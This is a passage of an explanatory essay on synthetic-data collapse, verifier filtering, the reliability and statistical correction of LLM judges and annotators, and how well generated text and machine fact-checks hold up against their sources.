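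They also write that accumulation works only if developers can tell real data from synthetic data, which seems to be wrong. In the procedure that Dey and Donoho analyse, each model learns from all the data without distinguishing the two. Developers only have to keep the old text, and Schaeffer's team points out that the big companies already have large collections from before generated text became widespread. The difficulty is with new facts, which those collections don't contain.

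### How good a filter has to be

Another way to prevent collapse is to check generated data before training on them. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) first tested whether a model's outputs include good answers to select. They trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task whose answers a computer can easily check. Its usual answer was within 1 percent of the correct one for 20.2 percent of the problems. When they kept 50 candidate answers for each problem, at least one was that accurate for 60.4 percent of the problems. But the model could not reliably pick out the good answers, and the candidate to which it gave the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2 percent.

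They then asked how reliable the picking has to be. Suppose a generator gives the wrong one of two labels with probability p. A verifier keeps a right label with probability φ and a wrong label with probability ψ. Among the labels it keeps, the right ones outnumber the wrong ones if

(1 − p)φ > pψ, which is the same as p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

In the idealised setting with unlimited data, a model trained on the kept labels becomes perfectly accurate if p is below this threshold, but learns the exact opposite of the truth if p is above it.

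For example, a verifier that keeps 90 percent of right labels and 30 percent of wrong ones has a threshold of 0.75. If the generator is wrong 70 percent of the time, 56 percent of the kept labels are right, and a model with enough data can learn the correct rule from them. If the generator is wrong 80 percent of the time, only 43 percent are right, and the filter fails. With no filter, or one that keeps labels at random, the threshold is 0.5.

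The result is encouraging because the verifier can be far from perfect, but it assumes that more data can average out the errors. The correlated errors described earlier would raise ψ on the questions where the generator is usually wrong. On those questions, a very large dataset could still teach the wrong answer, even if the verifier's overall record looked good.

A more capable model isn't always a better verifier, because general capability is different from the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-2 on news summaries it had generated, and the results were worse when Llama-3, the stronger model, selected the summaries than when Llama-2 selected them itself. Outside checking therefore isn't always better than self-selection.

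### Where repeated filtering leads

The threshold describes one round of training. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when developers generate data, filter it with a slightly wrong verifier, and retrain, many times over.

Their model is again linear regression, in which an outcome y depends on inputs x through a set of true values θ*. The verifier has its own idea of those values, centred on θc. It accepts a data point if

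|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc.

The left side is the distance between the data point and the verifier's prediction. On the right, r is the verifier's estimate of how far the truth might lie from θc, ‖x‖ is the size of the inputs, and σc is an allowance for ordinary noise. The verifier returns only yes or no, without revealing θc.

Sheen and Zhou (2026) note in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* that this set-up splits into separate problems, each with a single number, so an example with one number can show how it works. In this example, the true value is 10 and the verifier's centre is 10.5. With r = 0.5 and σc = 0.8, the verifier accepts numbers between 9.2 and 11.8. In each round, a model generates a very large set of numbers around its current estimate, with a standard deviation of 1, and the average of the accepted numbers becomes the new estimate.

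| Round | Starting at 12 | Starting at 9 | Starting at 10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 9.00 | 10.10 |
| 1 | 11.08 | 9.92 | 10.32 |
| 2 | 10.76 | 10.24 | 10.42 |
| 3 | 10.61 | 10.39 | 10.46 |
| 4 | 10.55 | 10.45 | 10.48 |
| Eventually | 10.50 | 10.50 | 10.50 |

The error of the model that starts at 12 falls from 2 to 0.5. The model that starts at 10.1 is already closer to the truth than the verifier, and its error grows from 0.1 to 0.5. The model that starts at 9 is nearly perfect after one round, then gets worse as it moves past the truth towards the verifier's centre. Its developer would get the best result by stopping early, but would need an independent measure of the truth to know when.

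Yi and colleagues prove that, in general, their procedure's estimate converges to θc wherever it starts, as long as the number of accepted samples keeps growing. A stricter verifier, with a smaller r, speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit. If the verifier is unbiased, so that θc = θ*, the estimate converges to the truth.

Filtering often helps at first because a model trained on little data has a lot of random error, and rejecting implausible samples removes some of it. But the filter's bias adds a different error, so retraining helps only as long as the reduction in random error exceeds the added bias. With no filter, extra synthetic data can limit the noise but never moves the estimate closer to the truth.

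This fits the earlier argument that an output cannot add information to its inputs. Each yes or no from a verifier is a new input of up to one bit, which can be useful if the verifier has information the model lacks.

*Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes filtering as redirecting collapse towards the verifier's errors. The paper puts the most that training can lose in the long run at C√(2ε), where C is the largest possible reward and ε measures how far the verifier's picture of the data is from the truth. With C = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.2. It is useful in practice because developers can estimate ε by testing the verifier on difficult cases with known answers.

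### The experiments on digits and news summaries

Yi's team tested the theory on images by training a small image generator on only 500 handwritten digits. A second program, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, was the verifier. In each round the generator produced new digits, the verifier kept the most realistic 10 percent of each kind, and the generator retrained on those.

Fréchet Inception Distance compares generated images with real ones, and lower scores are better. After 40 rounds, the best filtered model scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real digits. Without filtering, the images deteriorated badly. When the verifier was trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or even got worse.

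The verifier behind the best results had learned from all 60,000 real images, and its choices gave the generator information about digits beyond the generator's own 500. So the generator did not get from 500 digits to nearly the quality of 60,000 on its own.

The summarisation experiment has a similar feature. Yi's team fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, on an eighth of the news articles in the XSUM dataset, then had it summarise the training articles. They scored each summary by how many words it shared with a journalist's reference summary in the dataset, and retrained the model on the top eighth. Scores on test articles rose over the first few of 15 rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, they fluctuated around the starting value.

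The experiment shows that a model can improve a fair amount from choices between its own outputs, without seeing the reference summaries the verifier used to make those choices. It doesn't show that a judge without reference summaries would have worked, and a developer who had them all could have trained the model on them directly.

Yi's team says that the verifier can be "a human or a better model", and the mathematics is the same for both. The theory therefore supports bringing in outside information, which doesn't have to come from people. A proof checker that correctly decides whether a proof is valid has no bias on that question, so repeated training against it shouldn't pull a model towards invalid proofs. People have a θc too, so a model repeatedly trained on the notes that Community Notes raters approve will probably pick up any misconception the raters share.

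### Strict filters and missing cases

Making a filter stricter doesn't always help. Sheen and Zhou studied a verifier that compares answers with the exact truth and accepts those within a distance δ of it. In some settings, reducing δ first lowered the error and then raised it, because the verifier accepted too few samples for the model to learn from. This happened when they updated only part of the model and froze the rest, as developers often do to save money. Mistakes in the frozen part kept affecting which samples the verifier accepted.

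They also found that some randomness in the generator is useful. If a model's estimate is 12 and it generates only numbers very close to 12, a verifier looking for 10 has no good samples to select. With more spread, some samples land near 10 by chance. When every part of the model can change and enough samples pass, halving δ relative to the spread cuts the inherited squared error to about a sixteenth. Too much spread makes the results worse again because most samples are then useless.

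Filters can reduce variety too. Yi's team thinks its digit verifier rejected unusual digits more often than typical ones, which may be one reason the images stopped improving. A stricter filter of that kind could make rare styles disappear faster, even while average quality rises.

A filter also can't restore what the generator no longer produces. If a model has stopped describing hairless cats, even a perfect verifier will have no descriptions of them to approve. Someone has to add new examples from outside the loop, such as photographs or a breeder's records. It makes no difference to the training whether a person or a machine collects them, as long as they come from actual cats.

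## Whether a model's labels can replace human labels

Developers often use model judges to filter synthetic data. They also use them to grade finished models, and social scientists use them to label texts such as party manifestos. People used to do nearly all of this labelling. A model judge can replace them on some tasks, but finding out how often it is wrong usually takes human labels.

### How a model judge works

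A model judge is usually an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. The prompt contains the criteria, the question, the answer or answers to grade, and sometimes a correct answer for comparison. The model generates a verdict, such as "correct", a score from 1 to 5, or the letter of the better of two answers. A program then reads the verdict and stores it as the label.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tests judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, cites an early finding that strong LLM judges matched people's preferences on general chat tasks more than 80 percent of the time. Part of the remaining disagreement comes from known biases. When a judge compares two answers, their order can change the verdict. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) also reports that judges tend to favour longer answers and answers that contain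 lists, whatever their quality, and that they rate their own outputs above those of other models.

Order bias is fairly easy to handle. A developer can run each comparison twice with the answers swapped and discard the verdicts that change, or have the judge score each answer in a separate prompt, as the dental study did. But Feng, Wang and colleagues found that even leading models often change their verdicts on hard pairs, so discarding those verdicts removes many of the labels for hard pairs.

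A judge's preference for its own style is harder to remove. Later work cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* links this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, not only to which model wrote it. A judge from another company may therefore still favour a model's answers if the two companies trained their models on similar text.

These biases have not disappeared. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, used one leading model as a judge and reproduced the behaviour described in earlier research at the first attempt. This was only one model, and the strength of each bias may differ in newer judges.

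Running a model judge again is not a good way to check its verdicts. One study of two small judges found that their scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with a human panel's scores.

### With and without a reference answer

A model's labels can match human labels almost completely when the model has a correct answer to compare with. Goloburda and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade short factual answers against reference answers, and had a person grade a sample of the same answers. The two agreed on 98.0 percent of answers to questions with one right answer, and 99.3 percent where several were right. With a reference answer, the model mainly has to recognise, for example, that "Robert Zimmerman" and "Bob Dylan" are the same person, which is much easier than knowing who wrote a song.

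Longer answers are harder to grade, even with a reference. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents remember long tasks, found that its judge matched human labels on 92.67 percent of 300 answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, the figure was 88.3 percent. That judge was too strict and often rejected correct answers that gave little detail.

*Climate Finance Bench* (2025) asked judges to separate "correct" answers from "incomplete" ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, agreed with a person 83.9 percent of the time on a loose measure that accepted either grade, but only 68.7 percent of the time on a strict one. Newer models may do better, but a reference answer doesn't determine how much detail is enough.

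Without a reference or a source, a judge can easily miss an error. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a chatbot that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, but answered that they didn't give enough information to estimate it. A judge that received only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. With the passages added, the same judge pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

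Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on a large collection of claims, with and without the source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the worst judge with the documents did far better than the best one without them.

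A reference can also do harm if a question has many acceptable answers. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a correct reference summary instead of the news article, the judge did no better than when it had neither. Giving it the article improved its precision, but adding the reference summary removed 82 percent of that gain, probably because the judge treated harmless differences between the two summaries as errors.

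Feedback from a judge that lacks the relevant material can make a model's answers worse. In one experiment by Kumar's team, a model revised its answers using complaints from a judge that had not received the instructions. The share of instructions the answers followed fell from 84 to 70 percent. When the team told the model to revise but gave it no feedback, the share rose to 87 percent.

The team works at a start-up, and only 32 of the 81 predictions it tested met the numerical targets it set beforehand. The measured effect of the source documents is therefore more convincing than the paper's general theory of judges.

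### How to correct a judge's score

A judge that is wrong 20 percent of the time doesn't simply make every score 20 points too high or too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, separate two error rates. Sensitivity, q1, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Specificity, q0, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a model's true accuracy is θ, the judge will on average report

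p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1).

Statisticians have used this correction for medical screening tests since 1978. It works only if q0 + q1 is greater than 1, which means the judge does better than guessing.

Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge has q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7. The judge accepts 450 of the right answers and 150 of the wrong ones, so the measured score is 60 percent. The formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.5, the true score.

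This judge also makes models look more alike than they are. A model whose true accuracy is 90 percent scores 84 percent, so a 40-point gap between the two models shrinks to 24 points. Scores are too high for models with a true accuracy below 75 percent and too low for those above it.

In the legal test, for example, the judge accepted 62.1 percent of the answers and people accepted 72.0 percent. From the published counts, q1 is 0.85 and q0 is about 0.97. If the judge accepted 50 percent of another model's answers, the corrected score would be about 57 percent. This assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models' answers, which may be false if it favours one model's writing style.

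The judge's verdicts alone aren't enough to estimate q0 and q1. A reported score of 60 percent could come from the judge above grading a model with a true score of 50 percent, or from a perfect judge grading a model with a true score of 60 percent. To tell these cases apart, people have to label some of the answers, including enough right and wrong ones to estimate both rates.

Those estimates add uncertainty. In the example, suppose people label 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and the judge grades an unlimited number more. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected score has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Having people label 200 random answers and ignoring the judge would have given a margin of about 7 points.

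A judge that is equally good at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones has to be right more than about 85 percent of the time for this correction to beat using the human labels alone. That threshold applies when the true score is 50 percent, which is the most favourable case. Lee and colleagues checked whether seven current judges were accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test for judges.

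The correction still works if the share of right answers differs between the human-labelled set and the new one, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. A team can therefore reuse one set of human labels for several tests.

### Why correction saves at most half the human labels

If the human-labelled answers are a random sample of the test, prediction-powered inference is a more efficient method. It takes the judge's average score over a large set of answers and adds the average of the human label minus the judge's label on the human-labelled answers. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its labels are less informative, so that in large samples its estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone.

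Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method of combining the two kinds of labels can beat this refined version for right-or-wrong scores. Even with unlimited judge labels, each human label is worth at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

human labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels. In the running example ρ² is 0.375, so the limit is 1.6. The 200 human labels could be worth up to 320, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

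Under their main theorem, ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's labels are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it grades. Using the judge can then at most halve the number of human labels needed, so a team that needed 1,000 still needs at least 500.

The model's errors are either caught or missed by the judge. The judge's own mistakes are the model errors it misses plus its false alarms, which are correct answers it flags as wrong. Missed errors count toward both totals, so if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, it must raise at least as many false alarms as it catches real errors. At most half of the answers it flags are therefore wrong.

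Suppose the model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge grades 900 of the answers correctly. At best, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and flags 100 right ones. Each human label is then worth 1.8 human labels used without the judge. If the judge catches only 50 of the wrong answers and flags 50 right ones, each label is worth about 1.25, even though the judge agrees with people just as often.

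High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 and 5 others right, while model B gets the same 80 and 15 others right. On the 15 questions A gets wrong, the judge gives the same wrong answer, so A scores 95 against the judge's labels. B scores only 85, although it is the better model.

Dorner and colleagues found a similar, though less neat, result when they used Llama-3-70B's answers as the answer key for ten leading models on a general-knowledge test. The judge was right 79 percent of the time, but the resulting ranking was badly out of order. Their experiments also suggest that savings are usually below the limit. The savings factor stayed under two except when strong 2024 models judged a much weaker one, Llama-2-7B.

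The theorem matters most for the newest models, because they may well be better at the task than any available judge. Using a new model as its own judge doesn't avoid the problem, because it will tend to mark its own consistent errors as correct.

The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If a judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor rises from 2 to 20. A judge with a reliable answer key can reach that level on short factual questions, and a proof checker can do better. The limit also applies to people who are less accurate than the model, so replacing the judge with poorly trained crowd workers wouldn't help.

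Newer methods still start from a small set of human labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use such a set to estimate a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then find the score that best fits all the labels within those ranges. Their method allows a little bias to reduce random error, so the theorem about unbiased methods doesn't strictly apply to it. One version cut mean squared error by up to about 30 percent compared with the strongest alternative they tested, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

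### What labelling errors do to research findings

Social scientists usually want to compare groups of texts, for example to find out whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's labels lead to the wrong answer to such questions in *Large Language Model Hacking*.

"Large Language Model Hacking: Quantifying the Hidden Risks of Using LLMs for Text Annotation" covers 37 labelling tasks from published studies. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels for these tasks, using different wordings of the instructions. Each of 2,361 hypotheses was then tested for statistical significance twice, once with human labels and once with the models' labels. If the human-label result is taken as correct, the best models tested led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, and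 the smallest models for about half.

The models' labels hid real differences more often than they created false ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5 percent for detecting humour to more than 65 percent for classifying political ideology with some models. It was close to 70 percent when a result was near the usual threshold for statistical significance. Wording the instructions carefully changed the overall risk very little.

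Researchers could also easily get the result they wanted by choosing among the models and a handful of prompts. They could find a significant effect for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no true effect, and could reverse the direction of a real difference 68.3 percent of the time. Readers of the finished study would have little chance of noticing.

When a model's labeling errors differ between groups, adding more model labels doesn't remove the bias and can make a false difference look more certain. Suppose 30 percent of each party's speeches are about the economy, but a model labels 32 percent of one party's speeches that way because of how that party phrases things. With 50,000 speeches from each party, this false difference would be highly significant in a standard test.

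Baumann's team found that 100 human labels controlled false positives better than 100,000 model labels. The false-positive rate was around 10 percent with only the human labels, and between 30 and 40 percent when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. A small human sample produces fewer false positives partly because it rarely detects small effects, real or not, so it is a poor way to find subtle ones.

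Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Even with 1,000 human labels and no model labels, about 20 percent of the conclusions were wrong.

Baumann and colleagues tested models available in 2025. The more capable models had a lower risk of leading to wrong conclusions, so the best models of 2026 would probably have a risk below 31 percent. But the task explained more of the risk than the model's accuracy did, and even very accurate models sometimes led to wrong conclusions. The human labels surely contain some errors too, so a few of the conclusions counted as wrong may have been right.

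### When models pass as annotators

The strongest evidence for replacing people comes from comparing models with individual annotators. Human labels are often imperfect, and annotators disagree with each other, so it seems unfair to reject a model just for disagreeing with them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a procedure for comparing a model with individual annotators, which requires at least three annotators and 50 to 100 labelled items.

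The researcher sets aside one annotator at a time and checks whether that person's labels or the model's agree better with those of the remaining annotators. Suppose two people call a comment offensive and a third doesn't. When the third person is set aside, a model that answered "offensive" matches both remaining annotators and the third person matches neither, so the item counts for the model. If the model and the person match the others equally well, the item counts for both.

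For each annotator, the test calculates the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the model. Because human labels cost more, the test subtracts an allowance, ε, from the annotator's share. With ε = 0.1, a model with a share of 0.85 could beat an annotator with 0.90, if there are enough items to rule out luck. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

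Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets covering language and images. At least one combination of model and prompt passed on nine of the datasets. The models were from 2024, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than the open ones. Trying many combinations on the same items makes a lucky pass more likely, but nine out of ten is still impressive.

More recent tests point the same way. They often use Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance:

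κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Kappa's adjustment for chance agreement matters because two people who each label 90 percent of items "correct" at random will agree 82 percent of the time, yet their kappa will be zero. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between human raters, and between 0.781 and 0.816 for the model judges it classed as human-like.

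*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared model judges with five experts on three kinds of score. On each, agreement between the judge and the experts' combined labels fell within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. On whether a proposed law was valid, the judge's kappa was 0.82, at the bottom of the experts' range of 0.82 to 0.91.

These results are a good reason to use a model for the tasks it was tested on, especially if the alternative is a single annotator. They show that the model labels roughly as people do, which doesn't guarantee that its labels are correct. If the annotators share a misconception, a model with the same misconception can match their labels. For questions of taste or offensiveness, a researcher may only need the model to match the group.

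Passing the test is also weak evidence that the model's errors are spread evenly across groups. A test on 100 items is too small to detect the two-point bias in the speeches example. A researcher who plans to compare groups should therefore also check the model's labels against human labels within each group.

### Benchmarks that models helped to write

Testing a judge or a fact-checker requires a benchmark with trustworthy labels, but people now use models to help write and clean those labels too. If they use models like the ones being tested to determine which labels are correct, the test partly measures how much the models agree with each other.

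*CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) presents an automated fact-checker and tests it on datasets of labelled claims. To look for bad labels, the researchers used the same three models that they ran inside the fact-checker. When all three agreed on a verdict that contradicted the dataset's label, the researchers compared the evidence and marked cases where the dataset's evidence was outdated or incomplete. They removed these cases from the cleaned version of the test.

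Some of the labels were clearly wrong. One dataset labelled a conversation factual even though it described Michael Jackson's *Dancing the Dream*, a book of poetry, as a song. In another case, the models' disagreement with the label is harder to defend. The dataset labelled as true a claim that the US Surgeon General had previously said masks were not effective at protecting the public from the coronavirus. All three models labelled it false after reading that officials had later reversed their advice and explained it differently, but the reversal doesn't change what the Surgeon General had said earlier.

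Removing such cases can greatly raise a score. The researchers found 57 of them among the 500 test claims in one dataset. If a system got 400 of the 500 right and all 57 were among its errors, removing them would raise its score from 80 to about 90 percent.

Eldifrawi and colleagues also ran tests without the cleaning, as a precaution, and had three people review 100 of the disputed cases. The reviewers largely agreed that the new evidence was better. But the datasets contained 375 disputed cases, and the models could still have misread the better evidence. It would be safer to have people review a random sample of all the labels, including those the models agreed with, because any errors the models shared would otherwise stay in the test.

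Human reviewers can catch many errors when they check every item. Goloburda's team had GPT-5 rewrite 592 questions in three ways. Reviewers changed or rejected 8 percent of the questions that allowed several answers, 16 percent of those that should have had only one, and 41 percent of those that were meant to be ambiguous. The last figure was so high because GPT-5 often removed too much or too little context.

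Sometimes a model produces most of the ground truth because human labels are too expensive. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories in the code-rating experiment described earlier, in which Wahi measured a judge against what seemed to be expert ratings. Wahi's team adjusted a model until its ratings were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, then used it to rate the other 39. He acknowledges that this puts a model in the position his paper argues against, but says the alternative was no benchmark.

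### Judging research proposals

The case for model judges is weakest on questions where even experts can't easily check the answer. AI companies hope to automate safety research, which would require models to recognise a promising research idea before anyone has tried it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this ability with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark includes only labels in which the researchers reported strong confidence.

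Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these labels 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

With only 92 pairs, random guessing will usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so Fable 5's result is weak evidence that it does better than chance. The gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate is harder to explain by luck.

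A reader of the forum post on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 generated little text and couldn't search the web. More time might raise both scores, or change which proposals the researchers prefer.

A larger test would reduce the role of luck. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a major conference. Its labels come from reviewers' soundness scores for those papers, so they too record expert opinion. A model that disagrees with the experts about a proposal could still be right, and someone would have to carry out the research to find out.

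## Whether generated claims and machine fact-checks hold up against sources

Most factual claims are easier to check than research proposals, because a reader can open the cited source and look for the claim there. But only 4 percent of respondents across 27 markets say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026). Whether the source supports the claim depends on the kind of text and on whether the model had the source available when it wrote.

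### Generated Wikipedia articles

Wiki Education teaches students and other newcomers to edit Wikipedia, and brings in about 19 percent of the English edition's new active editors. In January 2026 it published *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a careful check of generated text against its citations.

The organisation ran all 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178 of them, about 6 percent, all written after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. About half the staff then spent a month in summer 2025 reviewing the flagged articles.

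Only 7 percent of the flagged articles, about 12 in all, cited sources that didn't exist, which was fewer than they had expected. The rest cited real, relevant sources, but more than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification because the sources didn't contain what the articles said. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

When a cited source is real but doesn't contain the claim, the claim may still be true, but the citation gives no reason to think so. This error is harder to catch than an invented source, because checking it means reading the source rather than just searching for its title. Wiki Education's staff thought most of the text looked acceptable until they tried to verify it. They cut some articles down to a few lines, moved others back to drafts and proposed some for deletion. This took far longer than the editors had probably spent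 creating the articles.

The review's main weakness is that nobody checked human-written articles the same way. New editors also misread sources and attach citations to the wrong sentence, and the review doesn't show how often. Staff could have checked a random sample of the 2,900 unflagged articles, ideally without knowing which articles had been flagged. Still, it's hard to believe that newcomers with the source in front of them would get nearly every cited sentence wrong.

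The review also provides little evidence about careful use of a chatbot, because Pangram might never have flagged text from an editor who checked each sentence and rewrote most of them. The two-thirds figure is best understood as a failure rate for text pasted in more or less unchanged from models available up to mid-2025.

In a more recent test that found the same pattern, researchers in Switzerland and Germany asked models 950 questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. They scored separately whether a cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references on the research questions from 38.6 to 7 percent. Its rate of unsupported content fell from 83.9 percent but was still 29.5 percent. Anthropic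 has since released newer models, so these exact rates are out of date.

### What changed after the review

From the autumn of 2025, Wiki Education used Pangram to check its participants' edits in near real time, and emailed anyone whose text was flagged. It advised participants never to paste a chatbot's output into Wikipedia. Based on the earlier trend, it expected about 25 percent of participants to add generated text to live articles that autumn, but Pangram flagged live edits from 5 percent of them.

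Wiki Education's July 2026 update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, adds that the share of student content that Pangram flags has fallen every term since its peak in spring 2025, to just above 10 percent. This isn't directly comparable with the 5 percent figure, which counts people rather than text and covers only live articles.

Neither number measures how much unverifiable text reached Wikipedia. Wiki Education says it has no good way to tell how much generated text Pangram misses, and students can now use "humanizers", programs that disguise such text. These programs could explain some of the fall, although the emails and training probably account for a good part of it.

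When Pangram flags text, staff take it out of the live article and ask the student to confirm each claim by quoting the paragraph it came from. If the student can do that, the text may go back. A human makes the final decision, and the process works equally well for text that Pangram flagged by mistake. It also persuaded some instructors, who set out to verify work that students swore they had written themselves and found that the claims weren't in the sources.

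The organisation does recommend chatbots for finding sources, spotting gaps in an article and commenting on a draft. It surveyed seven classes about these uses, and 87 percent of the 102 responses described the tools as helpful. People use the chatbots' suggestions on where to look, but write the drafts and make the final decisions themselves.

### Wikipedia's rule

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's volunteer editors adopted a rule that prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with some exceptions (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). Editors may still use AI to help with translations and minor copyediting, though Wiki Education discourages both.

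The stated reason for the rule is that generated text often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies, including verifiability. Editors were also struggling with the workload, as more and more reports to administrators concerned text from language models.

An accurate, well-sourced paragraph is equally useful whoever wrote it, so a reliabilist might object that the rule judges text by its author. But editors don't know in advance which paragraphs are accurate, and a volunteer may need hours to check an article that a chatbot can produce in a minute. If most such articles fail, rejecting them all saves a lot of work and loses little. The case for the rule would weaken if models began to cite reliably, or if a program could do the checking. Wiki Education says it is looking for such a program.

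### Summaries of a supplied document

Models make fewer unsupported claims when they are given the source, but they still make some. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting such errors, gives each model more than 7,700 articles and asks it to summarise each one using only that article. The articles range from news stories to technical manuals and are up to about 32,000 tokens long. Vectara's detector, which is also a model, scores every summary from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, excluding articles the model declined to summarise.

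*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that, as of 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent. Newer models weren't consistently better. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6 percent, lower than all four of the newest models.

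A rate of 12 percent means that the detector flagged about one summary in eight. It doesn't mean that 12 percent of the sentences were wrong, since one bad detail can get a whole summary flagged. The rate also measures agreement with the article rather than truth, so a summary that repeats a mistake in the article should pass, and one that corrects it should fail.

As with any model judge, the detector's own errors also distort the rate, so differences of two or three points between models may mean little. If newer models paraphrase more freely and the detector tends to flag accurate paraphrases as errors, false alarms could explain part of their poor results. Testing this would require people to check a sample of the summaries.

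### Answers about the news

Questions about current events are harder because the chatbot has to find the right article as well as report it correctly. Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time* describes a 2025 test organised by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, in which journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 percent, and major accuracy problems in 20 percent.

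The 45 percent figure is easy to misquote because an answer could have a significant problem without containing a false statement. The journalists also marked answers down for confusing opinion with fact or leaving out context. Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* adds that Gemini had problems in 76 percent of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. Some errors were clear, as when Copilot gave the wrong results for Portugal's parliamentary elections because it missed the May 2025 vote.

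The products have changed since then, but Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that a Polish repeat of the study, presented in January 2026, had similar results.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reports more positive results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. For ten weeks in 2026, its team put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day and compared the replies with answers it had prepared. The chatbots were accurate on many of the questions, and none repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. Their mistakes were typically outdated figures or policies, or rules for one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied everywhere.

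Full Fact chose only 22 questions, all with answers its staff could write down beforehand, so its results don't contradict the EBU's. They suggest that the remaining errors are often about time and place. A reader who checks such an answer may find a source that supports it but is out of date.

### How a machine fact-check works

Programs can also check claims. A machine fact-check has four steps: a person or program picks a claim worth checking, then the program searches for evidence, judges whether the evidence supports the claim, and writes an explanation. Researchers usually supply the claims when they test these programs, so the tests seldom cover the first step. On X, the AI programs that write Community Notes rely on users for much of that step.

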